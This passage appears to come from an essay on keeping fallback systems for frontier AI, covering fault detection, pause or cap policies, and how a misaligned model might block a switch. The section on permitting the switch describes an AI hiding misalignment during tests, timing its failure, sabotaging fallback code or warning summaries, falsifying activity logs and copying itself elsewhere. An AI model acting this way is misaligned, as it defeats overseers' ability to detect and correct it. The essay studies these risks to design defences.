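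Some jobs have no safe state to fall back to. If a company's frontier model defends its network against attackers who also use frontier models, a fallback model three years out of date may lose. The fallback then has to perform nearly as well as the system it replaces, so the sceptic's demand for parity applies again. Verified software can help, within the limits of its specification.

### Recognising the fault

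Operators have to notice a fault before they can switch to a fallback. Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* examined 55 software incidents from 1962 to 2023, mostly in aerospace. In 85% of them, the software produced wrong output instead of stopping. A simple timer can detect a program that has stopped, but wrong output can look normal. A misaligned language model would presumably also keep producing answers, most of them good.

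Recognising that the fault affects a whole kind of AI is harder still. When one model deceives its testers, its developer will suspect that model's training and try again, which is usually reasonable. Suppose there is a 5% chance that language models share a deep fault, and that a given laboratory's tests have an 80% chance of turning up alarming behaviour if the fault exists and a 20% chance if it doesn't. One laboratory's report of such behaviour would raise the chance of a shared fault to only 17%, while independent reports from three laboratories would raise it to 77%.

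In practice, the laboratories would not be independent, because they use similar data and training methods. Alarming reports from three laboratories might mean only that all three had adopted the same bad training method. Testing older models in the same way would help distinguish a recent mistake from a deeper fault, so old models are worth keeping even if nobody wants to use them.

An obvious fault, such as text that hijacks every model, would probably convince people within days that the whole paradigm is flawed. Misalignment that models conceal during tests might never produce three alarming reports. People are therefore most likely to recognise a paradigm-wide fault when it shows up through attacks or crude errors, and least likely when it is concealed misalignment, the kind of failure that most worries people like Bengio.

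People may also recognise the danger but be unwilling to act on a suspicion. Suppose a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm, and withdrawing all frontier models would do 50. A government that compared only expected harms would withdraw the models once the chance of catastrophe exceeded 5%. If a fallback prevented 60% of the harm from withdrawal, that harm would fall to 20 units and the threshold to 2%. A good fallback can therefore make an early switch more likely. Older models could often provide this benefit too, but not if they are under the same suspicion.

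### Whether a misaligned system would permit the switch

Unlike the shuttle's software, which could fail at a bad moment only by chance, a misaligned AI system might choose when to fail. If it understood the fallback, it could behave well until switching would no longer let people recover. A rule to switch only after visible trouble would then fail.

One of Sha's conditions for a safe design is that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part or the software that connects them. Frontier AI could easily violate this condition. A model that writes the fallback's code, manages its servers or summarises the warning signs for the people who decide whether to switch has a way to prevent the switch. Some of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had learned how to falsify their activity log, so a switch that depended on such a log would be unreliable.

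Developers could copy several of the shuttle's precautions. They could run the fallback on separate machines that the frontier system can't change, limit the information it takes from that system, include a switch that people operate directly, and practise using the fallback. None of these precautions requires the fallback to be a new kind of AI, although different code and developers might make it harder to sabotage.

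Switching to the fallback also removes a model only from the computers the operator controls. If a misaligned model has copied itself elsewhere, the operator can still move the hospital and the power grid to the fallback. This keeps essential services running and might save many lives, but it doesn't stop the model from acting on other computers.

Dependence can also become irreversible without any misalignment. Suppose a hospital can work by hand for one day, and its fallback takes eight hours to start. Over the next few years, the hospital replaces its clerks and connects more equipment to its frontier model, until it can work by hand for only two hours. The fallback still takes eight hours to start, so it would now be ready six hours too late. An organisation that wants to keep a fallback would have to limit how much it depends on the frontier system, much as the 777's normal controller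 stays within the range of the older one.

### A pause or a cap

Everything so far assumed that the frontier keeps moving. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

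A trailing paradigm could catch up if the frontier stood still, but a short pause would do very little for one that is far behind. Suppose an alternative has 1% of the frontier's effective compute, and cheaper chips and better methods keep making each dollar 2.5 times as effective every year. The alternative would close the gap in about five years on a fixed budget, or in two if its budget also grew fourfold a year. A six-month pause would bring it to only 1.6% or 3.2% of the frontier's effective compute, respectively.

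The type of rule matters as much as its length. A ban on all large training runs would stop the alternative too, and might preserve the gap. A limit on capability could let the alternative catch up even if it applied to every paradigm, because the alternative starts well below the limit and would match the leading paradigm once it got there. A limit on computing power would let an efficient alternative catch up, but would hold back one that needs ten times as much computation for the same results.

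Catching up would make the alternative a better fallback than older models in more situations. When it is three years behind, it is the better choice only if the fault goes back more than three years. If a long cap reduced the lag to six months, it would be the better choice even if the fault had been in frontier models for only a year.

A cap could also make the alternative more dangerous. The measure suggested for the proposed limits is perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. It is a poor measure of a system that plans from video or learns only from its own experience. If laboratories could not improve their language models any further, they might put tens of billions of dollars into a paradigm that the rule didn't cover. That would close the gap much faster than any public programme could, but nothing would then stop the new paradigm from passing the limit. If Byrnes is right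 about brain-like AI, this would be one of the worst ways to slow AI development.

Governments could avoid this by limiting what AI systems can do, however they are built, though nobody yet has a good measure of capability that works for every kind of AI. Such a rule would not hinder a fallback, which does not need to exceed the frontier. The rule could also require developers to have a tested fallback, among other safeguards, before passing the next limit. Companies have little reason to pay for a fallback today, and this requirement would give them one.
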